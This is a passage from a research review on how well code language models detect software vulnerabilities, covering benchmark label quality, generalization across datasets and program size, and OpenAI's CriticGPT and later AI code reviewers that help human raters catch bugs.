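*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed how much poor data had inflated the older scores. The researchers merged four collections into a new one, PrimeVul, and removed the duplicates. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions were copies of functions in the training set. The researchers labeled a function vulnerable only if it was the only one its commit changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. They also trained detectors on older commits and tested them on newer ones.

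StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.3% when trained and tested on BigVul, but only 3.1% when trained on BigVul and tested on PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul raised the PrimeVul score only to 18.1%, even though the training and test functions came from the same collection and most of the labels were right. Vulnerable functions make up about 3% of PrimeVul and 6% of BigVul, which lowers F1 on PrimeVul somewhat but can't explain a fall this large.

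Ding and colleagues also introduced a test that pairs a vulnerable function with its repaired version. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, and a detector gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable one and clears the repaired one. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right. StarCoder2 got 2.3% right, and GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.9%.

Later general-purpose models have hardly improved on this. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models on 200 PrimeVul pairs, and the models got between 7% and 18% right. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9% and GPT-5.2 scored 8%. Models do worse than random guessing because they tend to give both versions the same answer. If a model flags every function with probability p, whatever the code, it gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right,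 and its F1 on a balanced set is 2p/(1 + 2p). With p = 0.9, it gets 9% of pairs right but has a respectable-looking F1 of 64%.

The same formula gives p(1 − p) for the share of pairs a model reverses, flagging the fixed version and passing the buggy one. Subtracting this share from the share it gets right therefore removes the effect of how readily it raises alarms. On a larger pooled set of 1,000 pairs, Opus 4.8 got 17.7% right and reversed 1.9%, which shows some ability to recognize the repair, but not much. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs.

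These results are weak evidence of how well such models find vulnerabilities in a whole program, because the models saw one function at a time, with no callers, and couldn't run anything. A model that flags the repaired version isn't always wrong, since that version may contain another flaw or be unsafe in some other program. Models can do much better if they first write out how the code should behave. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system by Wang and Huang that does this and gets 64% of PrimeVul's test pairs right.

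### Eight training sets and one outside test

A more direct test of generalization is to train on one dataset and test on another. Li, Bui and colleagues did this in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), using eight training sets and six language models of up to about 3 billion parameters. They tested each model on held-out functions from its own dataset and on BenchVul, a benchmark they built for the purpose. BenchVul contains 50 vulnerable functions and 50 repaired ones for each of the 25 types of weakness that the nonprofit MITRE ranks as most dangerous. Half the functions in every test set were vulnerable, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

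UniXcoder was the strongest of the six models on most datasets. The last column gives the share of each dataset's labels that earlier manual checks found correct, where Li and colleagues report it.

| Training set | Own held-out data | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.776 | 0.519 | 0.552 | 25% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.595 | 0.523 | 0.517 | 36% |
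| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 | 0.621 | 52% |
| DiverseVul | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.697 | 60% |
| PrimeVul | 0.549 | 0.64 | 0.706 | 86% |
| CleanVul | 0.665 | 0.695 | 0.674 | 91% |
| SafeCoder | 0.713 | 0.716 | 0.676 | not given |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 | 0.730 | not given |

Training on BigVul produced the best score on the dataset's own data and the worst on BenchVul. All six models trained on BigVul scored at least 0.66 on its own data but only 0.51 to 0.58 on BenchVul. UniXcoder flagged about nine in ten of both the vulnerable and the repaired functions in BenchVul. Across the six training datasets whose share of correct labels is known, accuracy on BenchVul rises with that share.

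The researchers built their own training set, TitanVul, by merging seven public datasets and using language models in several roles to examine each fix and challenge the first verdict. This left 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes. UniXcoder trained on TitanVul scored 0.584 on held-out TitanVul functions and 0.767 on BenchVul. DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 0.583 and 0.788 on the same two tests. CodeBERT did not benefit, as it flagged almost nothing after training on TitanVul and scored 0.504.

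Li and colleagues credit the quality of the data, which is a good explanation of why training on TitanVul beats training on BigVul on the same outside test. Training on all the public datasets combined, without the filtering, gave only 0.647. But the quality of the training data can't explain why the same trained model does better on BenchVul than on TitanVul's own held-out functions. The two test sets must differ, and BenchVul is probably easier. Its makers kept only flaws that a reader can understand from a single function, and checked them by hand. When they couldn't find enough real examples of a type, they had language models write some. The table supports this reading, since the outside score is higher than the held-out score for five of the eight training sets, though only negligibly for SafeCoder.

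Wrong labels in the held-out TitanVul data could explain part of the gap. If a detector's true accuracy is a, and a random share e of the test labels is wrong, its measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. For label errors alone to lower accuracy from 0.767 to 0.584, about 34% of the labels would have to be wrong. That seems high for a filtered dataset, so missing context and harder flaws in TitanVul probably contribute too.

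The improvement on BenchVul is then closer to hard-to-easy transfer than to easy-to-hard. Rising difficulty is also a poor explanation for BigVul's result. A detector that drops to near chance on cleaner, more self-contained cases has probably learned peculiarities of its dataset. Li and colleagues raised UniXcoder's accuracy further, to 0.874, by adding artificial examples to TitanVul, but the same procedure had generated some of BenchVul, so the model may partly have learned the generator's style.

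### Simple functions that are hard to learn

*Smart Cuts* (Lan, Menzies and Xu, 2025) found something close to an inverse relationship between a function's complexity and the difficulty of its bugs, so greater complexity can't simply be taken to mean greater difficulty. The researchers trained small code models and measured the probability that the model gave to each function's recorded label after each pass through the data. They called a function hard to learn if this probability stayed low on average, below 0.3, and fluctuated little.

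The training sets contained equal numbers of vulnerable and clean functions, but between 62% and 84% of the hard ones were labeled clean. Lan and colleagues suggest that some of these contain undiscovered bugs, in which case the model may be right and the label wrong.

The hard vulnerable functions were mostly short and simple. The table compares their averages with those of all vulnerable functions in the training data. Tokens are the small pieces a model splits text into, and cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function.

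| Dataset | Tokens, all | Tokens, hard | Complexity, all | Complexity, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 531 | 104 | 14.8 | 3.6 |
| DiverseVul | 766 | 83 | 22.9 | 2.4 |
| Devign | 504 | 478 | 12.0 | 11.8 |

Unlike the other two datasets, Devign has nearly as many vulnerable functions as clean ones and covers only two projects, which makes it less realistic.

Lan and colleagues think short functions may lack the context a model needs. Wrong labels are another likely cause. Fixes to the hard BigVul functions changed 5.7 lines on average, against 9.6 overall. Many functions that a commit touches only incidentally, like the zstd functions that gained a logging call, would also have small changes. A model could also have learned that long functions are usually vulnerable, which would make it more likely to miss short vulnerable ones.

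Removing the 207 hardest BigVul functions from training raised F1 from 0.485 to 0.588, which fits the idea that many of the labels were misleading. Removing 207 random functions instead raised it to 0.536, so only about half of the gain came from choosing the hard ones.

The finding therefore shows only that a function's length and complexity are poor measures of difficulty for these detectors, at least with labels like these, and not that simple bugs are harder to detect. A three-line function can still be one step in a long path through a large program, and neither measure reflects that.

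### Rare types of vulnerability

Another way to look for a shift between familiar and unfamiliar bugs is to compare common bugs with rare ones. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that draws on past vulnerabilities. A language model reads old security fixes and writes down the rule that each bug broke, for example that a program must check a server's name against its certificate. When the detector examines new code, it retrieves related rules and past cases, then reasons about whether the code breaks those rules.

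On PrimeVul's pairs, the system got 17.2% right with DeepSeek-V3 and 22.8% with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The scoring was stricter than usual because a second model also had to accept the detector's explanation of the bug. The system also found an unknown vulnerability that broke the same rule as an older one, so knowledge of past bugs can help find new bugs with a familiar mechanism.

Zhu and colleagues ranked the 62 types of weakness in their test data by frequency and split them in half. The more common half contained 91.7% of the vulnerable functions. Each system's percentage is how often it correctly identified the root cause.

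| System | Common types | Rare types |
|---|---|---|
| VulInstruct | 38.4% | 28.8% |
| GPTLens | 25.8% | 24.9% |
| VulTrial | 21.4% | 14.4% |

GPTLens, in which some AI agents propose vulnerabilities and others criticize the proposals, did about equally well on both halves. VulInstruct beat it by 12.6 percentage points on common types but by only 3.9 on rare ones. That would make sense if a library of past fixes helps most with the types it has many examples of. But the rare half contains only about 35 functions, so changing a few answers could erase the pattern. Rare types also aren't necessarily hard to detect. Hard-coded passwords are scarce in these datasets, but people can often spot one by reading a single line.

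### How much of the failure is due to difficulty

Zhang and Chen provide the clearest measurement of how bad labels affect scores. They took five detectors trained on BigVul and scored them again after correcting the labels and removing unresolved cases. For LineVul, a detector based on a small language model, F1 fell from 0.855 to 0.594. Its precision halved because many of its apparent successes had matched wrong labels. Retraining on the corrected data raised F1 to 0.665. However, retraining mainly helped the detectors with the functions whose labels had changed. When the researchers left those functions out of the test, four of the five detectors did worse after retraining than before.

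Bad labels don't fully explain the detectors' poor results. On corrected data merged from all three datasets, the best of the five detectors found 40% of the vulnerable functions, and 45% of its alarms were correct. Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the detectors are small by current standards. But the training and test functions came from the same collection, as they did when StarCoder2 scored 18.1% on PrimeVul. Neither experiment trained on easy bugs and tested on hard ones, so a shift in difficulty is not a natural explanation for either failure. Missing context and unverified "clean" labels are better explanations.

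Most of the documented failure therefore seems to come from bad labels, surface cues and missing context. There is little evidence that difficulty has a separate effect, mainly because none of these studies varied difficulty while holding the other factors constant. A fair experiment would give detectors the surrounding program and use vulnerabilities confirmed by execution. It would sort these by a measure of difficulty such as trace length, then train detectors on the easier ones and test them on the harder ones. Zhang and Chen's 15,890 distinct confirmed functions could supply the faulty examples. Reliable clean examples are harder to get, which is one reason to plant bugs. The experimenter then knows exactly how the faulty version differs from the original, even if the original contains other bugs.

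## CriticGPT and bugs planted by people

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI used planted bugs to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code written by ChatGPT. Leike, who managed the team, had argued in 2023 that AI assistance would let people check bugs they could not have found themselves.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters overlook a bug, training can reward the model for writing it. OpenAI wanted a critic that would show raters what they had overlooked.

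### How OpenAI trained the critic

CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with them. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open only files inside the directory "/safedir". The function only checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so files in a directory with a similar name would also pass. CriticGPT pointed this out. It also criticized the function for only being able to read files, although the task had not asked for more.

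Most of the training data came from the first three of these steps:

1. A contractor edited an answer from ChatGPT, usually a short piece of Python, to insert a subtle bug. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once.
3. The same contractor ranked four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three, and the fourth was the contractor's own description. The contractor also rated whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, missed anything serious, or contained invented problems or trivial complaints.
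4. A reward model learned from the rankings to predict how highly a person would rate a critique.
5. The critic practiced writing critiques, and reinforcement learning made the ones that the reward model scored highly more likely.

The check in step 2 deliberately but mildly selects for bugs that the critic misses. If a critic catches a bug with probability q on each try, the bug passes the check when the critic misses it at least once in three tries, which has probability 1 − q³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time. OpenAI did not strictly enforce the check, but the check still made the bugs noticeably subtler.

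After training, OpenAI added a search to control how much the critic says. The search starts a critique four times, each time forcing the model to quote a passage and comment on it. The reward model keeps the best two, the critic continues each of them in four ways, and this repeats until there have been four rounds. That produces 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates, from which the search picks the one with the highest value of

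reward score + m × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a reward score of 0.4. With m = 0.1, the short one wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With m = 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Critiques chosen with a larger m catch more bugs but also include more invented problems. The standard version of CriticGPT made four comments on average.

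### Planted bugs and natural ones

OpenAI tested the critic on planted bugs that the team had kept out of training and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a rater had already noticed and described. The planted bugs were more severe. They were also harder for people to find, as one would expect given that somebody had already caught the natural ones.

Training used mostly planted bugs, so success on the natural set is transfer from harder, artificial bugs to easier, real ones. This is useful evidence about transfer between kinds of bug, but not about easy-to-hard generalization. Neither set includes natural bugs that no rater had noticed, because they have no labels.

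The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on a typical example. On planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time, and the model caught many more of the bugs. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews and, to a lesser extent, because they did not know particular libraries. They acknowledge that some people could surely outperform the models.

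Training on planted bugs transferred to natural ones. Without the search, CriticGPT caught more natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training on ordinary data. But a critic trained this way also partly learns which mistakes contractors think of planting, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Without the search, it could also be less thorough on natural bugs than the production version of ChatGPT, which had received more training.

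McAleese and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT models of different sizes missed planted bugs. By extending the trend, they estimated that matching CriticGPT without its special training would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining compute. They call this a naive extrapolation. The estimate also applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT had trained on, so the advantage on natural bugs is probably smaller.

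Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both test sets. The researchers suspect that disagreement between raters was the cause. GPT-4, rather than people, graded this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

### Why a known bug makes raters agree

When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques of an ordinary flawed answer, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed considerably more when the code had a planted bug and they could read its description. Of all the questions on the form, they agreed most on whether a critique mentioned the known bug.

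Without a reference bug, a rater has to find the faults in the code, check every claim in both critiques, and decide which omissions matter. Two raters can differ at each of these steps. When raters have a reference bug, much of their work is checking whether the critique describes a fault they already understand.

Disagreement matters because it usually means that the labels are noisy. Suppose two raters each independently pick the better critique with probability a. They then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If a is 0.6, they agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from random guessing. If a is 0.9, they agree 82% of the time. A reward model trained on labels from raters who are right only 60% of the time gets little useful information from each comparison.

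More recent benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether comments by AI reviewers matched bugs that people had confirmed. Human judgments and a panel of AI judges agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had three expert developers judge 60 reviews. The experts also had to decide whether comments unrelated to the known bug were useful, and agreement between pairs of them was only 0.48 to 0.75.

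However, giving a reviewer a true reference can make it look better than it would be in practice, where a critic's claims may be false. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, removed a necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches. GPT-4.1 noticed 53% of the omissions unaided and all of them when told exactly what was missing. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, went from 7% to 100%. But on a small set of real patches, when GPT-4.1 received automatically compiled evidence that nobody had checked, it caught 91% of the faulty patches and also rejected 86% of the correct ones.

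A reference also covers only the planted bug, so when a critique reports a real bug that nobody planted, the rater has to judge it without help.

### Errors that people had missed

Two of OpenAI's experiments come closer to testing the errors that matter most for oversight. In the first, the researchers ran CriticGPT on many answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers.

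The two percentages have different denominators, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a test in which no critic chose the answers. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all answers, for example, the flagged answers with problems would have made up 6% of all answers. The critic would then have helped people find the same number of problems with a quarter of the reviews. Wrong critiques may also have persuaded the contractors who read them. Most of the tasks did not involve code, so the result is better evidence about transfer to other subjects than about subtle bugs.

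The second experiment used difficult programming-contest problems, where tests show which solutions work. Contractors saw one solution that passed and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. Critiques did not help them significantly. The errors were natural and hard for people to spot, and the labels did not depend on human judgment, so this experiment tested difficulty more directly than either main test set. The critic was an early version without the search, and it wrote only one critique per solution. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce the solutions, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critiques failed to help because less computation went into them than into the solutions.

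Current models can sometimes help on such code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes a test on 116 medium and hard contest-style problems, again without running the programs. Reviews by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed from 71.6% to 89.7%. Opus's own programs passed 91.4% of the time with or without its own review, but reviews by GPT-5.5 lowered that to 82.8%. The test measured whether the final programs passed, not whether the reviews helped people judge them, so it is only partial evidence against OpenAI's negative result.

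### Letting models plant the bugs

McAleese and colleagues saw the difference between planted and natural bugs as a major limitation, and suggested training models to plant more realistic ones. Simple attempts produce poor bugs. According to *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026), GPT-4 gave away some of the bugs it planted for an earlier benchmark by mentioning them in variable names or comments. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), where a model plants bugs and learns to repair them, plain prompting led to superficial one-line changes. Requiring each bug to make a test fail isn't enough to solve the problem. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that bugs can become less realistic when unit tests provide the only reward, and proposes tying the process to collections of reference bugs.

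Another approach is to let bugs arise by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to add features to existing programs and kept the changes that broke a test. These changes touched 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 when the agents broke the code on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41% of the accidental bugs and 55% of the deliberate ones. GPT-4o repaired 19% of the accidental bugs and 13% of the deliberate ones, so accidental bugs are not harder for every model. These figures also measure repair after a test has failed, which is a different task from noticing a bug.

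Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested detection directly, using code that describes computer chips. For each of 42 designs, twelve AI models reviewed one version with a real mistake by a language model and one with a single mechanical change, such as a swapped operator. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the artificial one in 9 of 504. By contrast, OpenAI's contractors, who were trying to beat a critic, had produced bugs that were harder to catch than the natural set. The planter's method and effort, and the choice of natural bugs for comparison, therefore matter more than whether a bug was planted.

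### From snippets to repositories

McAleese and colleagues listed several limits of CriticGPT. The code was short, with answers averaging fewer than 400 tokens. The critic saw one block of code and could not look at other files. The researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines. The critic also still invented problems much more often than people did. People working with it invented fewer problems than the critic alone, but more than people working without it.

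OpenAI has since removed the restriction to isolated snippets. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) presented GPT-5-Codex, a model trained specifically for code review that can follow dependencies through a code base and run the code and its tests. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that CriticGPT influenced this work but was unsuitable for practical use. It also reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could access the repository and run code. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

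False alarms have also become less of an obstacle, partly because OpenAI chose to give up some recall. In the team's account, a comment is worth showing when

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The reviewer should then stay silent if the comment has less than about a 21% chance of being right. This makes sense for everyday work, but it may suppress a tentative warning about a subtle bug. The threshold should be much lower if the possible bug is a serious vulnerability.

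Inside OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Anthropic released a similar product in March 2026, in which several agents look for bugs and check one another's findings, but a person still has to approve each change. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.

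Such figures show that the comments are useful, but not how many bugs the reviewers miss. Pereira and colleagues tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. Their AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best systems in the test, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of them. Trębacz and colleagues also measured recall, but only on problems that people had already confirmed.

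The tradeoff between coverage and false alarms also remains. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an AI auditor read short programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of them, and eight readings combined caught 30.0%, but the auditor also flagged 16.0% of correct programs at least once.

#### Bugs that human reviewers caught and bugs they missed

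CRBugBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, provides a useful comparison for judging how far reviewers have improved. It contains 500 open-source pull requests with a bug that a human reviewer caught before the change was merged into the program, and 500 with a bug found only afterwards. AI agents could explore the repository and run code. The table gives the share of known bugs that each agent identified in its first five comments.

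| Model | Caught by people before merging | Found only after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

All ten models in the study did worse on the bugs found later, which suggests that bugs people overlook also tend to be harder for models. The gap may have other causes, since the two groups come from different records and it is easy to make mistakes when tracing an old bug to the change that introduced it. Still, Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that remained in the code after human review, a much stronger result than OpenAI could report for CriticGPT. The models had not trained only on easy bugs, so their success does not show easy-to-hard generalization. Both groups also leave out bugs that nobody has found yet.

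Models are quickly getting better at finding bugs. Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, while Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. CodeRabbit, which sells code review, reports in *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra caught about 22% more known bugs than Opus 5 in its test, and up to 33% more when the review involved several files.

Bugs spread across a program are less of an obstacle than they were, but bugs that depend on distant code are still harder to detect. In CRBugBench, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines. Agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so finding the right file was rarely the main problem. Sometimes they trusted a comment or description of what the code should do, when the code did something else.

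The agents also did considerably worse on 800 pull requests from two large private repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of these bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the gap in performance. Among the open-source projects, repository size had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the size of the change and other factors. But someone reviewing a pull request knows where to start, unlike someone searching an entire program for an old bug.

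## Program size in two 2026 benchmarks

A bug in a large program can be hard to find because there is a lot of code to search, or because the path from an attacker's input to the fault is long. The two often occur together, but they affect a detector differently. A detector can search 10,000 functions one at a time, so its chance of recognizing a flaw that fits inside one function doesn't depend on how many other functions there are. More functions only mean more work and more false alarms. Each piece can be as short as the training examples, so the detector may not need to extrapolate to longer inputs in this kind of search.

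A detector has to follow a long path as a whole. If it gets each step right with probability r and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability rⁿ. With r = 0.9, that is 48% for 7 steps, 39% for 9 and 4% for 30. With r = 0.99, it is 74% for 30 steps. The theorems on length generalization are relevant to this second kind of size.

### VulnGym and the length of the path

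In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted real vulnerabilities by trace length. They started from 184 security advisories for 23 popular open-source projects, published between November 2025 and April 2026. For each vulnerability, they marked the trace from the entry point, where outside input arrives, through the code locations in between, to the critical operation, where the flaw takes effect. In Open WebUI, for example, text that a user saves as a prompt passes through several components before the program inserts it unsafely into a web page. Some flaws have several entry points, so the benchmark has 408 annotated entries, each checked by two people.

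AI agents received the program along with the advisory's title and description, so they knew what flaw to look for. This makes the task easier in one respect than searching for an unknown bug. The agents could read and search files but not run the program. An advisory counted as found if the agent located both ends of at least one of its paths to within five lines.

Ji and colleagues split the advisories into those with traces of up to 7 locations (110 advisories), exactly 8 (31) and 9 or more (31). They tested four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, and all four did worse as traces got longer. The models with 2 and 4 billion parameters found some advisories in the shortest group and none in the other two. The 9-billion-parameter model found 6.4% of the advisories in the shortest group, 3.2% in the middle one and none in the longest. The 27-billion-parameter model did best in every group but found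 only 12.9% in the longest.

These percentages come from very small counts. The 9-billion-parameter model found 7 of 110 advisories, then 1 of 31, then 0 of 31. Even if its success rate had stayed at the first group's 6.4%, it would find none of 31 advisories about 13% of the time. The 4-billion-parameter model also beat the 9-billion one on the shortest traces. The main evidence for a decline is that all four models show the same pattern.

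Ji and colleagues also tried three stronger models on the longest traces, each with three different agent programs. The best combination, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with OpenHands, found 7 of the 31 advisories (22.6%), which is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 40%. The same model found only 3 with Claude Code, so the choice of agent program can matter a great deal. The test didn't include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it doesn't show the limits of current AI.

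Three further tasks help separate searching from following a path. Given the critical operation, the best agent located 19% of the entry points. Given the entry point, the best agent located 30% of the critical operations. Given both, agents recovered between 31% and 54% of the intermediate locations, and most of the locations they listed weren't in the reference. Following a path therefore seems to be hard even without a search, although an agent could understand a path and still describe it using lines that the annotators hadn't chosen.

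VulnGym shows a gradient in difficulty, but not whether detectors can extrapolate along it, because nobody trained these models only on short traces. The range of lengths is also narrow, since the middle group consists of a single length and the longest group starts just one step later. The groups may differ in other ways, such as the projects they come from or the types of flaw. Trace length also depends partly on how finely the annotators divided the path.

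Trace length also has the practical drawback that nobody can measure it until someone has found the vulnerability. Researchers can therefore use it to organize an experiment on known bugs, but a company can't use it to determine how far its undiscovered bugs lie beyond its detector's training data. File size is a cruder measure, but anyone can calculate it in advance.

### HoF-Bench and the amount of source code

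*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 95 CVEs in eight open-source projects, including the widely used security library OpenSSL. The researchers work for or with AISLE, which sells AI vulnerability detection. AISLE's own system had found all 95 CVEs, so the benchmark leaves out any flaw that this system couldn't find.

The researchers told each detector which files to examine, usually one to a few with a median total of 911 lines, but not what was wrong with them. They ran ten inexpensive models on every CVE, four times with the source files alone and four times with an added briefing that a model had written about the component. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 terra, judged the reports and gave credit only to those that identified the right code path, cause, attack condition and impact.

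The best detector, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 CVEs over four passes. Detectors did worse when there was more source code, with a correlation of −0.47 between source size and how readily models found a CVE. Programming language also made a large difference, as these results with the briefing show:

| Language | CVEs | Recall of median model | Recall of best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
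| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The correlation with size was −0.53 among the C cases alone, so it isn't just a side effect of C programs being large. For flaws in authorization and authentication, an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript case, compared with 5.8 for PHP and 3.0 for C, so different types of flaw don't fully explain the difference between languages.

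It's less clear that the amount of code made the C cases hard. Simecek and colleagues suspect that the JavaScript and PHP flaws were usually visible within the files supplied, while the C flaws depended on information that built up over many function calls. If so, source size is partly a proxy for the length of the call chain. HoF-Bench doesn't sort its cases by that length, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

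Each model found about 12 to 20 more CVEs in four passes than in one. In 62% of the cases where a model found a CVE at least once, it did so in only some of its four passes, so many single-pass misses were partly due to chance. But every model missed the same ten CVEs in every pass, with and without the briefing.

### Is difficulty a single scale?

To compare detectors, Simecek and colleagues used essentially the formula that Kordi and colleagues used to rank exam questions. Each detector has one strength and each CVE has one difficulty. The probability of finding the CVE in a single pass depends only on the difference between them and a constant that sets the average level. If the constant is 0, a detector of strength 1 finds a CVE of difficulty 0 in 73% of passes and a CVE of difficulty 2 in 27%. The formula implies that the order of difficulty of the CVEs is the same for every detector.

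The researchers also allowed for similar results across passes by the same model on the same CVE. For each combination of model and CVE, they let p vary randomly around the value in the formula. A parameter κ controls the amount of variation, with smaller values giving more. This fitted the data much better than treating passes as independent. Letting some CVEs distinguish strong detectors from weak ones more sharply than others did not improve the fit further.

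That doesn't establish that difficulty is a single scale, because Simecek and colleagues never tried a model with several scales. They thought four passes per combination were too few to estimate separate skills.

A related workshop paper, *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* (Simecek, Cadek and Buran, 2026), had more data: 50 models, 50 CVEs and ten runs for each combination. It used a statistical model with three factors, so a detector could be strong in one respect and weak in another. The choice of CVEs probably made separate factors easier to see, because the researchers deliberately kept only CVEs that models found on some runs and missed on others. Removing the cases that nearly every model finds or misses weakens any common scale of difficulty. HoF-Bench kept such cases: with the briefing, all ten models found 21 of its CVEs and none found 11, which makes a single scale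 look more adequate.

Using several models instead of one also helps, but this is limited evidence for separate skills. In HoF-Bench, one pass from each of four leading models would be expected to find 68 CVEs, compared with 65 for four passes of the best model. In *Silent Failures*, repeating the strongest model until it had at least an 80% chance of finding 45 of the 50 CVEs cost $41, while a mixture of cheap models reached the same target for under $1. A single scale can fit these results if each model also has random strengths and weaknesses on particular CVEs, which κ allows. But a statistical model with one scale treats these strengths as noise, even if some reflect a real skill, such as knowledge of how certificates work.

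The same parameter, κ, shows why repeated passes have limited benefit. If a detector finds a CVE half the time on average and its passes are independent, the chance that ten passes all miss it is 0.1%. With κ = 6.8, the value in *Silent Failures*, the chance is about 1.8%.

The number of difficulty scales matters for easy-to-hard generalization. A bug that is hard because its path has 30 steps could have the same overall difficulty score as one that is hard because it breaks an obscure rule about certificates. Training on progressively longer paths might help a detector find the first bug but not the second. Success up to some overall difficulty level would then be a poor guide to success on harder bugs, unless those bugs were hard for the same reasons. Models also have to attempt a bug before it can have an overall score, so undiscovered bugs don't have one. Together, the two studies give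 reason to measure path length, language and specialized knowledge separately, even if a single score is enough to rank detectors.

### Cutting code into pieces

A more controlled experiment varied the amount of code around the same flaw. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, put the vulnerable lines at different positions in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters and filled the rest with other code from the same project. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, tended to miss flaws near the end of the longer files. The wrong locations the models gave in these files were mostly near the beginning.

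The researchers then cut 794 real vulnerable files into pieces and had the models read each piece separately. With the best piece size for each model and type of flaw, recall rose by 37% on average relative to reading whole files. For example, GPT-4 Turbo found 40% of the flaws that let an attacker insert scripts into a web page, up from 24%. Part of this gain may come from extra guesses. The models had to name one suspicious line per input, so they got ten guesses at a file cut into ten pieces.

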